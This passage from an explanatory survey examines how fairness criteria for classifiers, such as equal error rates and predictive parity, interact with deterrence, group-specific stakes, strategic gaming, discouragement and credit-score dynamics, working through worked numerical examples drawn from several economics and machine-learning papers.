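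| Crime rate | 22.2% / 35.7% | 24.0% / 37.0% | 28.1% / 40.6% |
| Risk at the threshold | 22% / 36% | 33% / 44% | 46% / 56% |

For group 1 with λ at 0.4, h(Δ) is 0.62, so the required likelihood ratio is 1 + (0.4 × 0.76)/(0.62 × 0.93), or about 1.53. For group 2 it is 1.36. Group 2 has fewer innocent people and more people at the margin, so the rule achieves more deterrence per wrongful flag there. An innocent person in group 2 is therefore more likely to be flagged, and could reasonably envy an innocent person in group 1.

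The last row shows that a common risk threshold is not the best rule either. The best rule also lowers the signal threshold for the group with more crime, but by less than a common risk threshold does.

Error-rate balance can still be best in a special case. The two groups have the same best threshold if the ratio (1 − CR)/h(Δ) is the same in both at that threshold. For example, suppose 20% of group 2 would offend under any rule and everyone else has the same distribution of temptation as group 1. Then 1 − CR and h(Δ) are both 20% lower in group 2, so the ratio does not change and equal error rates remain best for every λ. If group 2 instead had an extra 20% who would never offend, 1 − CR would be higher and h(Δ) lower, so the court should require stronger evidence against that group.

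Requiring equal error rates may also add little harm. With λ at 1, a single signal threshold of 1.2 for both groups raises total harm by the equivalent of only 0.1 crimes per 100 people, while the best common risk threshold, about 52%, raises it by 0.2. In this example, equal error rates are no longer exactly right, but they are still a better approximation than a common risk threshold. Other distributions of temptation could reverse that order.

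### Missed offenders and discouraged conduct

The weight λ applies only to wrongful flags, but a society might also dislike letting offenders go free, apart from the effect on deterrence. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004) analyses a court that cares about both kinds of mistake, as well as about accidents and the cost of preventing them. The paper studies negligence, where a person chooses how much care to take and the court judges that choice after an accident.

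If the court gives mistakes no weight beyond their effect on deterrence, the preponderance standard is best and base rates are irrelevant, as before. If mistakes also matter in themselves, the best standard depends on the base rate. When most people are careful, the court should require stronger evidence of carelessness than would maximise deterrence, because that protects the careful majority from mistakes, and when most are careless it should require weaker evidence. If one group were mostly careful and another mostly careless, this reasoning would put their thresholds on opposite sides of the one that deters best.

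Demougin and Fluet use the result to explain a difference between legal systems. Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, decide civil cases by the preponderance of the evidence and exclude much information about the type of person involved, which suits deterrence. Civil-law courts in continental Europe demand more certainty, and their standard seems to vary from case to case, as one would expect if they also aimed to avoid mistakes.

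Wrongful flags can also do harm by discouraging useful conduct that resembles an offence. In Jung and colleagues' model, the FPR affects behaviour only by making it less worthwhile to obey the law. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* adds people who are deciding whether to do something lawful that a court might mistake for a violation. A doctor might turn away high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit, or a firm might avoid a promotional price that looks like an attempt to drive out competitors.

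Lowering the evidence threshold deters some harmful acts but also some of these lawful ones. The best threshold depends on how many people would change their decision about each kind of act if the threshold moved slightly, how far the harm from a violation exceeds the violator's benefit, how much a lawful act is worth, and how often people have the chance to do one. Kaplow does not discuss demographic groups, but any of these factors could differ between groups, so equal error rates would again be best only by coincidence.

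Kaplow also objects to assigning a fixed harm to each kind of mistake, because part of the harm comes from behaviour that the rule itself changes. A fixed λ can represent the distress or lost liberty of the person flagged, but it is a poor substitute for modelling the patients whom doctors turn away. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds that counting a social harm for each mistaken sanction has an ambiguous effect on the best threshold. If the court demands stronger evidence, more people carry out the lawful acts that it could mistake for violations, so the number of wrongful sanctions may rise. In the λ formula, counting this harm always raises the best threshold, because nobody in that model gives up a lawful act for fear of a flag.

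### When the aim is accuracy

Developers usually train classifiers to be accurate. When people respond to the decision rule, an authority can increase accuracy either by judging them better or by changing their behaviour so that they are easier to judge, so accuracy may not be as neutral an aim as it seems.

In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty let the authority place any value on each of the four outcomes. They prove that the best rule always has a single threshold if people cannot cheat, but that it may spare the people with the strongest evidence against them and flag everyone else. We call this a reversed threshold (their term is "negative threshold").

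In Penn and Patty's first example, signals average 1 for people who comply with the law and 0 for people who offend, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so a low signal is evidence of an offence. Avoiding a flag is worth 4 to everyone. The cost of complying averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and is negative for the 16% of people who would comply without any incentive. The table compares the most accurate ordinary threshold, the most accurate reversed threshold and a rule that flags everyone. The accuracy and compliance figures in the first two columns are Penn and Patty's, and the other figures follow from their assumptions.

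| | Ordinary: flag signals below −0.26 | Reversed: flag signals above −1.55 | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| People who comply | 91% | 7% | 16% |
| FPR | 10% | 99% | 100% |
| TPR | 40% | 94% | 100% |
| Δ, in points | 29 | −6 | 0 |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of everyone | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| PPV | 27% | 92% | 84% |
| NPV | 94% | under 1% | – |

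The rule that flags everyone helps explain why the reversed threshold does so well. It is right about the 84% of people who offend when they have no incentive to comply, and wrong only about the 16% who comply.

Now the authority spares the people whose signals are below −1.55. Almost all of them are offenders, so this adds new mistakes equal to 6% of the population. But offending now improves a person's chance of being spared, and compliance falls from 16% to 7%. Mistakes about people who comply fall by about 9 points, which more than offsets the new mistakes.

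Behaviour is hardest to classify when half the population complies. The ordinary threshold makes people more predictable by persuading most of them to comply, and the reversed threshold by persuading most of them to offend. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a reversed threshold achieves 80.1% accuracy with 13% compliance, while an ordinary one achieves 78.7% accuracy with 81% compliance.

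The reversed threshold also flags fewer innocent people than the ordinary one, 7% of the population against 9%. It flags nearly every innocent person, but few people are innocent under it. An authority that counts wrongful flags but not crimes could therefore mistake the lower count for an improvement.

Penn and Patty warn that an authority applying the same aim to two groups may encourage compliance in one and discourage it in the other. Suppose a second group differs from the one in their example only in that its average cost of complying is zero. Without any incentive, 50% of this second group would comply, compared with 16% of the first. The second group's most accurate rule is an ordinary threshold at about −0.6, which is right 92% of the time and raises compliance to 96%. Under each group's most accurate rule, compliance is therefore 96% in the second group and 7% in the first, and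 the FPRs are 5% and 99%.

An authority would struggle to defend a reversed threshold in public, and it would have to know in advance how people will respond. In the original example, the reversed threshold also gains only 2 points of accuracy. But anyone who compared the two rules by accuracy alone would choose the reversed threshold, even though 93% of people offend under it.

### Aims that rule out a reversed threshold

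Penn and Patty's Theorem 2 gives three conditions under which a reversed threshold is never the best rule. In terms of flags, they are:

1. If a person is not flagged, the authority would rather that they were innocent than an offender.
2. If a person is flagged, the authority would also rather that they were innocent, even though the flag is then a mistake.
3. The authority does not prefer the wrong decision both for innocent people and for offenders.

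The first two conditions allow indifference. The paper states the third inconsistently. The theorem requires the right decision to be at least as good as the wrong one for innocent people *or* for offenders, but the informal explanation after it uses *and*. The proof needs only "or", and two of the paper's numerical examples depend on that reading.

The reasoning has two steps. Suppose first that people keep behaving as they do under the reversed threshold. That rule spares offenders more often than innocent people, so it can beat both flagging everyone and flagging nobody only if the authority prefers wrong decisions about both kinds of people. The third condition excludes this. Then let behaviour adjust. Under either of the simpler rules, offending no longer brings an advantage, so more people comply, and by the first two conditions the authority does not mind. (The published proof takes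 these steps in the opposite order. Its first step can fail when the authority cares much more about whom it spares than about who complies, but the theorem still holds.)

Accuracy violates the second condition. An authority that cares only about accuracy would rather correctly flag an offender than mistakenly flag an innocent person, even though only the first case involves a crime.

Minimising crime meets all three conditions. So does minimising crimes plus λ times the number of wrongful flags, if λ is at most 1. A reversed threshold is never best for this second objective, however large λ is, because flagging nobody leads to less crime than a reversed threshold and to no wrongful flags. Penn and Patty's Proposition 1 seems to contradict this, because it states that a reversed threshold can be best whenever any of the conditions fails. Its proof gives one example for each condition. The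 examples show that none of the conditions can be dropped, but not that a reversed threshold can be best for every objective that fails one.

Penn and Patty recommend a minimum precision as a safe alternative to accuracy. In their paper a "positive" decision is a reward, so the minimum applies to people who are *not* flagged. The authority spares someone only if the probability that they are innocent is above some number *p*. Such an authority gains when it spares an innocent person, loses when it spares an offender, and is indifferent about everyone it flags, so it meets all three conditions. In the example, fewer than 1% of the people spared by the reversed threshold are innocent, so that threshold would fail any meaningful minimum. However, the requirement still allows the authority to flag everyone, and it does not make error rates equal across groups.

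Requiring a minimum PPV, the share of flags that are correct, gives no such protection. An authority that gains from correct flags and loses from wrongful ones can gain only if there are offenders to flag, and it violates the second condition just as an accuracy-maximising authority does. In the example, if it weighs correct and wrongful flags equally, it does better with the reversed threshold than with any ordinary threshold. A regulator who required a PPV of at least 90% would approve the reversed threshold, which has a PPV of 92%, and reject the ordinary one, which has a PPV of 27%, even though nine in ten people obey the law under the ordinary threshold.

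## Restoring compatibility by changing the consequences

Error-rate balance and predictive parity conflict only when base rates differ, so an authority whose decisions affect behaviour could remove the conflict by equalising base rates. In Jung and colleagues' inspection model, the police do this unintentionally by concentrating on the group with more crime. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty instead let the authority vary the consequences of being flagged, so that the fine might be larger for one group than for the other.

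### Stakes as part of the rule

As in *Classification in Equilibrium*, complying with the law has a cost, *c*, which is negative for some people. The stakes, *r*, are how much better off a person is if they avoid a flag. Penn and Patty again count the favourable decision as "positive", so their true positive rate is 1 − FPR in the terms used here, and their false positive rate is the FNR, but the difference between the two is still Δ. A person complies if

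c ≤ r × Δ

This is the same condition as in Jung and colleagues' model, with *c* in place of the net gain from crime and *r* in place of the penalty.

The authority can therefore increase compliance by raising either Δ or the stakes. Raising Δ requires changing the error rates, but raising the stakes alters the base rate without changing the FPR or FNR. This makes the stakes useful for reconciling the two criteria.

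Penn and Patty define two further criteria, which concern incentives:

- Equal stakes: *r* is the same in every group.
- Aligned incentives: the rule does not push any group's compliance below the level it would have with no incentive at all.

The reversed threshold described earlier fails the second criterion, because it cut compliance from 16% to 7%.

Theorem 1 states that for any two groups, some rule with a positive Δ and some pair of stakes together achieve error-rate balance, predictive parity and aligned incentives, but it does not guarantee that the two stakes are equal.

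### The two steps of the proof

The first step is to equalise error rates. If the evidence is equally strong in both groups, a common signal threshold is enough. Otherwise, the authority sets a signal threshold for each group and flags a random share of the people on each side of it, choosing the shares so that the error rates match.

The table applies this method to the earlier example, in which offending moves the signal by one standard deviation in group 1 and by two in group 2. Each group's threshold is halfway between the average signals of its offenders and its innocent people.

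| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged when the evidence points to guilt | 72% | 56% |
| Share flagged when the evidence points to innocence | 0% | 16% |
| FPR | 22% | 22% |
| FNR | 50% | 50% |
| Δ, in points | 28 | 28 |

The evidence about group 2 is better, so the authority has to ignore more of it. It even flags some people at random when the evidence is in their favour. Penn and Patty fix the FNR at 50% to keep the algebra simple, so half of all offenders go unflagged. A version that ignored less evidence could keep Δ at 38 points in both groups, the most that the evidence about group 1 allows.

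The second step equalises compliance. The proof sets the stakes at zero for the group that complies more without incentives, and raises them for the other group until it complies equally often. With the same base rate and the same error rates, the four possible outcomes are equally common in both groups. The PPV, the NPV and the share flagged then match as well. (Penn and Patty define predictive parity for people who receive the favourable decision, which makes it equal NPV in the terms used here, but their construction equalises both.)

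Penn and Patty present this as a proof that a solution exists, not as a recommendation. If the first group's stakes are zero, a flag has no consequences for its members, so there would be little point in classifying them. The proof also works if that group has positive stakes and the authority adjusts the other group's stakes to match.

### When equal stakes are enough

Corollary 2 shows when the authority can avoid unequal stakes. Suppose group Y's compliance costs stochastically dominate group X's, meaning that for any given cost, a smaller share of Y than of X could comply at that cost or less. With the same stakes and the same Δ, Y will always comply less than X, so an authority that has equalised error rates needs unequal stakes to achieve predictive parity.

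If neither group's costs dominate in this way, there is at least one cost value below which the same share of each group's costs fall. The authority can then achieve error-rate balance and predictive parity with equal stakes by setting the stakes so that r × Δ equals that value. If the value is negative, the stakes must be negative too, which violates aligned incentives.

Penn and Patty give three examples with normally distributed costs. They don't specify a value for Δ, so the stakes and PPVs below assume an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 80%. Each cell gives the figure for group X, then group Y.

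| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of complying | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| Standard deviation of cost | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| Compliance without incentives | 50% / 16% | 50% / 16% | 50% / 84% |
| Stakes | 0 / 1.67 | 3.33 / 3.33 | −3.33 / −3.33 |
| Compliance under the rule | 50% / 50% | 84% / 84% | 16% / 16% |
| PPV | 80% / 80% | 43% / 43% | 95% / 95% |

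In the first example, Y's costs dominate X's, so equal stakes cannot equalize compliance. If the authority gave both groups stakes of 1.67, Y's compliance would still be 50%, but X's would be 84%. It could bring both groups to 84% by setting the stakes at 1.67 for X and 3.33 for Y. Y's stakes have to exceed X's by 1.67 whatever the shared compliance rate.

The second example satisfies all four criteria, but only at one level of stakes. Raising the stakes to 5 for everyone would increase compliance to 93% in X and 98% in Y, and the groups' predictive values would differ again. The authority would have to set the penalty to achieve parity, even if a larger penalty would reduce crime in both groups.

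In the third example, if the stakes are equal, the only way to equalise compliance is to make people want to be flagged, perhaps by fining those the authority clears. Compliance then falls sharply in both groups, and the PPV is higher than in the other examples only because 84% of people now offend.

### Giving an employer more than one thing to adjust

Somerstep and colleagues look for a solution that keeps the stakes equal. In their model, an employer pays everyone the same wage and hires from an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D. A flag is a refusal to hire. Workers can train in response to the hiring rule. The goal is a rule under which, after this training, both groups are equally productive and selection-rate parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity all hold.

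Theorem 3.2 shows that this is impossible if the employer hires everyone above a threshold on a single assessment, and one group either starts with lower skills or finds training more expensive. The assessment is equally accurate for both groups, so their error rates match only if they face the same threshold. But the same threshold gives both groups the same reward for training, and the group that started with an advantage keeps it. A similar result in the appendix applies to workers who choose whether to become qualified. If qualifying is costlier for D in the sense of Corollary 2, the rule can treat the groups equally only if nobody in either group qualifies.

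In Theorem 3.7, the employer considers several skills, some of which people can improve and some of which they cannot, and can weight each skill differently for each group. People put more effort into skills that carry more weight, so the employer can close the productivity gap between groups by adjusting the weights on the improvable skills, and equalize the error rates by adjusting the weights on the fixed ones. If there are enough skills of both kinds, many sets of weights satisfy every criterion.

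This invented example satisfies the equations in their proof. Group A starts one point ahead on skill 1, but the groups are otherwise alike. Training raises a skill by an amount equal to its weight.

| Skill | Useful for the job? | Improvable? | Average at the start (A / D) | Weight (A / D) | Average after training (A / D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
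| 3 | Yes | No | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

After training, D has caught up on skill 1. The groups now have the same average score and the same average level of useful skills, and the scores are equally informative about both groups.

However, the employer achieves this by ignoring the skill A leads in and encouraging A to work on a useless one. If it gave skills 1 and 3 a weight of 1 for everybody, the average total of useful skills would be 2 in A and 1 in D. In this example, equality makes A less productive without making D more productive. Other sets of skills may allow better solutions, but whenever the groups start with unequal useful skills, the equations require different weights for each group.

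Somerstep and colleagues conclude that their approach can achieve the goals of reform "without unequal treatment", and suggest that this could help where unequal treatment is illegal. Their conclusion holds only if equal treatment means equal wages and equal rates of selection and error. Under their approach, two applicants with identical skills can receive different scores because they belong to different groups, and a court might well call that unequal treatment.

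### What the authority has to know

Somerstep and colleagues assume that the employer has a correct model of how each worker will respond, including what training costs them, and some procedure for finding the best policy given that model. In their simulated labour market, their algorithm almost eliminated the gaps between groups in the data used to train it, but some gaps remained among workers outside that data. Even when the method succeeds, the groups become equal only in the long run, as new workers replace old ones.

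Penn and Patty's authority needs to know less, but it still has to know how costly compliance is in each group, and each person observes only their own cost. Suppose it uses the stakes from their first example, but Y's average cost is 1.5 instead of 1. Y's compliance is then 31%, not 50%, and the PPVs are 80% in X and 90% in Y. If the authority could measure compliance, it could keep adjusting the stakes until the two groups' compliance matched.

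### Whether unequal consequences are fair

When the stakes are unequal, error-rate balance no longer makes a rule envy-free. If the authority sets fines that give X stakes of 1.67 and Y stakes of 3.33, a wrongly flagged person in Y loses twice as much as one in X. Innocent people in Y face the larger fines because other people in their group find it harder to comply.

The authority could reduce this unfairness by using rewards. Only the difference between the two outcomes matters for behaviour, so paying people in Y a bonus when the authority clears them has the same effect in the model as fining them more when it flags them. This seems workable for grants or benefits, but is less attractive for crime, since the authority would also be paying the offenders it fails to catch.

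Unequal stakes based on race or religion would face serious legal obstacles in many places. In 2025, the body that writes sentencing guidelines for England and Wales planned to advise courts that they should normally obtain a pre-sentence report for offenders from certain groups, including ethnic and religious ones. These reports only inform the judge about the offender and the sentencing options. Even so, the government objected in *New law to ensure fairness for all in court* that the plan risked "differential treatment before the law", and legislated to block it. The UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025) bars guidelines on the reports from including any provision "framed by reference to different personal characteristics". Giving some groups a larger penalty for the same verdict would depart much further from equal treatment. In the United States, the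 statute *28 USC 994* requires federal sentencing guidelines to be neutral as to race, sex, national origin, creed and socioeconomic status.

Penn and Patty leave open whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy, but they cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court decision, as accepting that unequal treatment may be warranted where a neutral rule harms one group. This reading is doubtful because, although the Court required employers to justify such rules, it also said that Congress had prohibited discriminatory preferences for any group.

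### The comparison with income-scaled fines

Penn and Patty point out that institutions already attach different consequences to the same decision, through means-tested benefits and fines that depend on income. Finland has had such fines since 1921, as Kaila (2026) explains in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* A driver caught at more than 20 km/h over the limit receives a number of "day-fines" that depends on the speed. Each is worth one-sixtieth of the driver's net monthly income above €255, minus €3 for each dependant. For 12 day-fines, a driver without dependants would pay €336 on a monthly income of €1,937, and €761 on an income of €4,062. In San Francisco, automated speed cameras lead to fines of $50 to $500, with reductions for people on low incomes who qualify.

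These precedents support unequal stakes less than they seem to. In Penn and Patty's model, *r* measures how much a person wants to avoid a flag, not a sum of money. If €100 matters half as much to a rich driver as to a poor one, charging the rich driver €200 makes their stakes equal. Finland also bases the fine on each driver's own income, whereas the model's authority sets the stakes for a whole group.

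The two policies can treat the same group in opposite ways. Suppose people in a poorer group offend more because they have worse legal ways to earn money. A day-fine system would fine them less than richer offenders, but Penn and Patty's second step would make being flagged hurt them more, so that they complied as often as the richer group.

Public support for income-scaled fines does not seem to come from a wish for equal compliance either. In *Income-Based Fines*, Payne and Kaila surveyed people about speeding policies. Respondents were willing on average to give up €144 million in government revenue for income-based fines, but the amount did not depend on how the policy would change the behaviour of richer and poorer drivers.

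People may also not respond to the stakes in the way the model requires. Kaila found no sign that drivers kept just below the speed at which Finland's income-based fines begin, even among the quarter with the highest incomes, whose fines rise by about €500 at that point. Fines that were €200 larger on average did reduce reoffending by 15% over the next six months, mainly among high earners, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after a year. Kaila attributes this pattern to drivers misjudging a complicated schedule and learning from the fines they receive. In Germany, where the schedule is stable and the same for everyone, earlier research found that drivers did keep just below the speeds at which fines jump. Stakes that differ by group, and that the authority keeps adjusting, would be harder to anticipate than either country's fines.

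## Gaming, discouragement and gradual change

Besides choosing whether to offend, people may respond to a rule by altering the evidence without changing their conduct, or by giving up on acquiring a skill because employers won't believe they have it. A decision can also change someone's prospects without any deliberate response, as when a borrower defaults on a loan and their credit score falls.

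### Gaming at unequal cost

Gaming changes the signal but not the base rates. Chouldechova's identity therefore applies with the same p as before, so gaming cannot remove the conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity.

Gaming can create new errors, though, if some people can do it more easily than others. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study an institution that accepts applicants whose score reaches a published threshold. Their main example is the SAT, a US university admissions test, where coaching can raise a score without making the student better prepared. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, so nobody spends more than 1 on raising their score. Each increase costs at least as much in the disadvantaged group, B, as in the advantaged group, A. In this setting, a flag is a rejection, and unqualified applicants correspond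 to offenders.

If the institution faced only one group, it could classify everyone correctly by setting the threshold at the highest score that a barely qualified applicant could reach by spending 1. Nobody less qualified could reach that score. This threshold is lower for B, whose members raise their scores less with the same spending. But the institution has to use the same threshold for both groups, so it chooses one between the two ideal ones. Some unqualified applicants from A may then get in, and some qualified applicants from B may not. Under the best rule, only A can have an FPR above zero and only B can have an FNR above zero, however the institution weighs the two kinds of error.

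These errors occur only because separate thresholds are banned. If each group had its own threshold, classification in this model would be perfect, and both error-rate balance and predictive parity would hold.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidising B's gaming, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. In their example, true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants are qualified at 0.4 or above in A and at 0.3 or above in B. The error rates below follow from their figures and are given for A first, then B.

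| | No subsidy | Institution's best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaming costs that B pays | 100% | 56% |
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| FPR | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% |
| FNR | 32% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The subsidy makes the groups' costs more alike, which lets the institution set a stricter threshold. An applicant from B with a true score of 0.35 has to spend 0.99 to get in even after the subsidy, up from 0.47 before it. Nobody in either group gains. Hu and colleagues note that the institution could avoid this harm by offering the subsidy without changing whom it accepts.

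### Costs that error rates leave out

When an innocent person spends money or effort to avoid a flag, the decision not to flag them still counts as correct. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, therefore measure the social burden, which is the average cost that innocent people would have to incur to avoid a flag. The social gap is the difference in this burden between two groups.

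Suppose raising a score by one point costs €10 in one group and €20 in another, and innocent people in both groups are on average 3 points short of the threshold (counting those already above it as zero). The average burdens are then €30 and €60. If the institution raises the threshold to guard against gaming, and the average shortfall grows to 5 points, the burdens become €50 and €100, and the gap between the groups widens from €30 to €50. If every innocent person pays to reach the threshold, the false positive rate is zero in both groups at both thresholds.

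Milli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the groups' innocent members have the same features but one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. Under a condition on costs, it also happens when the groups' costs are equal but innocent people in one group tend to look riskier. They found the second pattern in a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raises its threshold to improve accuracy therefore widens the gap.

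The social burden can overstate the costs people actually incur, because it includes the cost of avoiding a flag even for people who would rather accept the flag.

### When a fairness constraint backfires

Even if gaming is equally easy for everyone, it can undo a fairness constraint. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) compare the most accurate classifier with a constrained one that gives up some accuracy to narrow a gap between groups. Neither uses group membership when making decisions. For classifiers based on a single score, they prove that gaming can make the constrained classifier less fair than the other if and only if the constrained classifier is stricter. The result covers gaps in selection rates, FPRs and TPRs, under conditions on how the score relates to group and outcome.

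For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 1 in the advantaged group and 0 in the other. The classifier flags everyone below a threshold, and the most accurate threshold is 1.

| Rule | Threshold | Gap in share flagged, without gaming | Gap if everyone can add 1 to their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 | 34 points | 34 points |
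| Stricter | 1.5 | 24 points | 38 points |
| More lenient | −0.5 | 24 points | 6 points |

Without gaming, the stricter and more lenient rules narrow the gap equally. The stricter rule narrows it by rejecting more people from the advantaged group who were just above the old threshold, and these people are well placed to regain acceptance by gaming their scores. Once people can add more than 0.75 to their scores, the stricter rule leaves a larger gap than the most accurate rule.

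Estornell and colleagues tested two methods of training fair classifiers on data about law students, crime in US communities, and COMPAS. Reversals were common in the first two datasets. They were infrequent in the COMPAS data when the classifier used many features, partly because the most predictive features were less closely related to race.

A fairness constraint can also change how many people game. *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, by Zhang, Khalili and colleagues, models a person as gaming if the cost is no more than the resulting increase in their chance of a favourable decision. In the earlier example, offenders' signals average 1. If gaming lowers an offender's signal by 0.5, it cuts the chance of a flag by 19 percentage points when the court flags signals above 0.5, but by only 9 points when it flags signals above 2. Moving a group's threshold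 to satisfy a fairness criterion can therefore encourage or discourage gaming.

Keeping the constraint secret doesn't solve the problem either. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) argues that the advantaged group exploits a constraint it knows about, but that a hidden constraint causes qualified people to be rejected. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that a requirement to treat similar people alike allows another kind of gaming, since applicants can imitate someone who has already succeeded.

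### Cheating as a third option

In these models of gaming, people's actions don't change whether they deserve a flag. Penn and Patty extend their model of compliance by letting people comply, offend openly or cheat. Cheating costs a fraction κ of what compliance would cost the same person, and it makes their signal more like a complier's. The authority still regards cheats as offenders.

Complying costs (1 − κ) × c more than cheating, so a person complies only if both of these conditions hold:

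c ≤ r × (reduction in the chance of a flag compared with offending openly)

c ≤ r × (reduction in the chance of a flag compared with cheating) / (1 − κ)

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the stakes *r* are 3, and the cost of complying averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Signals average 0 for open offenders, 1.75 for cheats and 2 for people who comply, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Cheating costs 40% as much as complying. The most accurate threshold flags everyone with a signal below 1.11.

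Penn and Patty model a single population, but their example also matters for comparisons between groups. Suppose a second group is identical except that cheating costs 95% as much as complying, so nobody in it cheats. The first figure in each cell is for the original group, in which cheating costs less.

| | Same threshold | Crime-minimising thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Flag signals below | 1.11 / 1.11 | 1.88 / 1.00 |
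| Share who offend, including cheats | 35% / 2% | 31% / 2% |
| FPR | 19% / 19% | 45% / 16% |
| FNR | 74% / 13% | 45% / 16% |
| Share flagged | 21% / 20% | 48% / 17% |

With the same threshold, people who behave the same way, whether they comply, cheat or offend openly, are equally likely to be flagged in either group. But the FNRs differ greatly, because nearly all offenders in the first group cheat. The groups' selection rates are also nearly equal, although one group has about 17 times as many offenders as the other.

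To minimise crime, the authority has to make cheating less attractive in the first group, which it can do only by setting the threshold that best separates cheats from compliers. Because their signals barely differ, this threshold flags nearly half of the innocent people in that group. Jung and colleagues' argument for equal error rates fails here because offenders' signals depend on their group, which violates their third condition.

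If the authority wants accuracy instead, the best rule may not be a threshold. In the original example, flagging only signals between −0.04 and 1.28 reduces cheating from 35% to 21% and raises accuracy from 61% to 62%. Some people with very weak signals are no longer flagged, which makes offending openly more attractive than cheating, and open offenders are easier to tell from compliers. But compliance also falls, from 65% to 63%. In another example, a rule that clears only a narrow middle band of signals is more accurate than any threshold, but 18% of people cheat under it, compared with almost nobody under the best threshold.

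### Discouragement

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) that equally able groups can end up with different skills because employers expect them to. In their model, workers decide whether to train, and employers then judge a noisy test result based partly on their beliefs about the worker's group.

The four grades of evidence from the earlier example can illustrate this. Here a flag means rejection, "offenders" are workers without the skill, and grade 4 is the worst test result. Suppose hiring an unskilled worker is twice as bad as rejecting a skilled one, so the employer rejects anyone with more than a one-in-three risk of being unskilled. In both groups, 20% of people will train if training raises their chance of a job by at least 30 percentage points, another 50% will train only if it raises that chance by at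 least 50 points, and the other 30% will never train.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the employer expects to be unskilled | 30% | 80% |
| Grades rejected | 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
| FPR | 20% | 50% |
| FNR | 20% | 5% |
| Δ, in points | 60 | 45 |
| Share who train | 70% | 20% |
| Share who are unskilled | 30% | 80% |

The employer's expectations are correct in both groups, its risk estimates are calibrated, and it applies the same risk threshold to both. Yet the gap exists only because of those expectations. If the employer had expected 30% of B to be unskilled, it would have rejected only grades 3 and 4, half the group would have had a reason to train, and that expectation would also have been correct. Calibration therefore cannot show whether a difference in base rates would exist under another rule.

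Equal error rates could close this gap. If the employer had to reject only grades 3 and 4 in both groups, Δ would be 60 points in B as well, and 70% of B would train. The employer would lose money at first, because until people in B responded, a B worker with a grade 2 result would have a 67% chance of being unskilled. The level of the error rates also matters. If the employer rejected grades 2 to 4 in both groups, the groups would have equal error rates, but A's skills would fall to B's level.

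Selection-rate parity may leave the gap in place. Suppose the employer keeps its rule for A, which rejects 38% of A's applicants, and has to reject the same share of B. It would have to hire everyone in B with grades 1 to 3 and a few with grade 4. Δ in B would fall to 42 points, so nobody else would train, and the employer would still expect most of B to be unskilled. Coate and Loury found that affirmative action can fail this way, although in other circumstances it eliminates the stereotype.

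*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds a similar effect when people can either game a classifier or genuinely improve. In its model, a fairness constraint can reduce the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and increase the advantaged group's. The effect is worse if the firm ignores how people will respond.

### Loans that raise or lower a score

Liu and colleagues, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), consider changes that need no strategy at all. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. They show that selection-rate parity and equal TPRs can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. (Their TPR is the share of people who would repay whom the lender approves, so equal TPRs in their terms are equal FPRs here.)

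Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan raises a person's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 150/225, or 67%. A bank that earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default will lend only to people whose chance is above 83%. People between 67% and 83% would benefit on average from loans the bank won't make, while lending to people below 67% lowers their expected score and loses the bank money on average.

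In this invented example, 70% of the advantaged group have a 90% chance of repaying, and the rest have a 50% chance. In the disadvantaged group, 30% have a 90% chance, 20% have a 75% chance and 50% have a 20% chance. The bank always approves the same 70% of the advantaged group. The table shows what happens to the disadvantaged group.

| Rule | Share approved | FPR | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
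| Bank's most profitable rule | 30% | 48% | +15.8 |
| Equal FPRs | 50% | 19% | +19.5 |
| Selection-rate parity | 70% | 12% | −1.5 |

Equal FPRs help because the extra loans go to people with a 75% chance of repaying. Selection-rate parity requires further loans to people who will probably default. If those people instead had a 70% chance of repaying, either criterion would raise the group's average score more than the bank's own rule does. The effect of a criterion thus depends on who receives the additional loans, which cannot be determined from the criterion alone.

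### Fair in training, unfair in use

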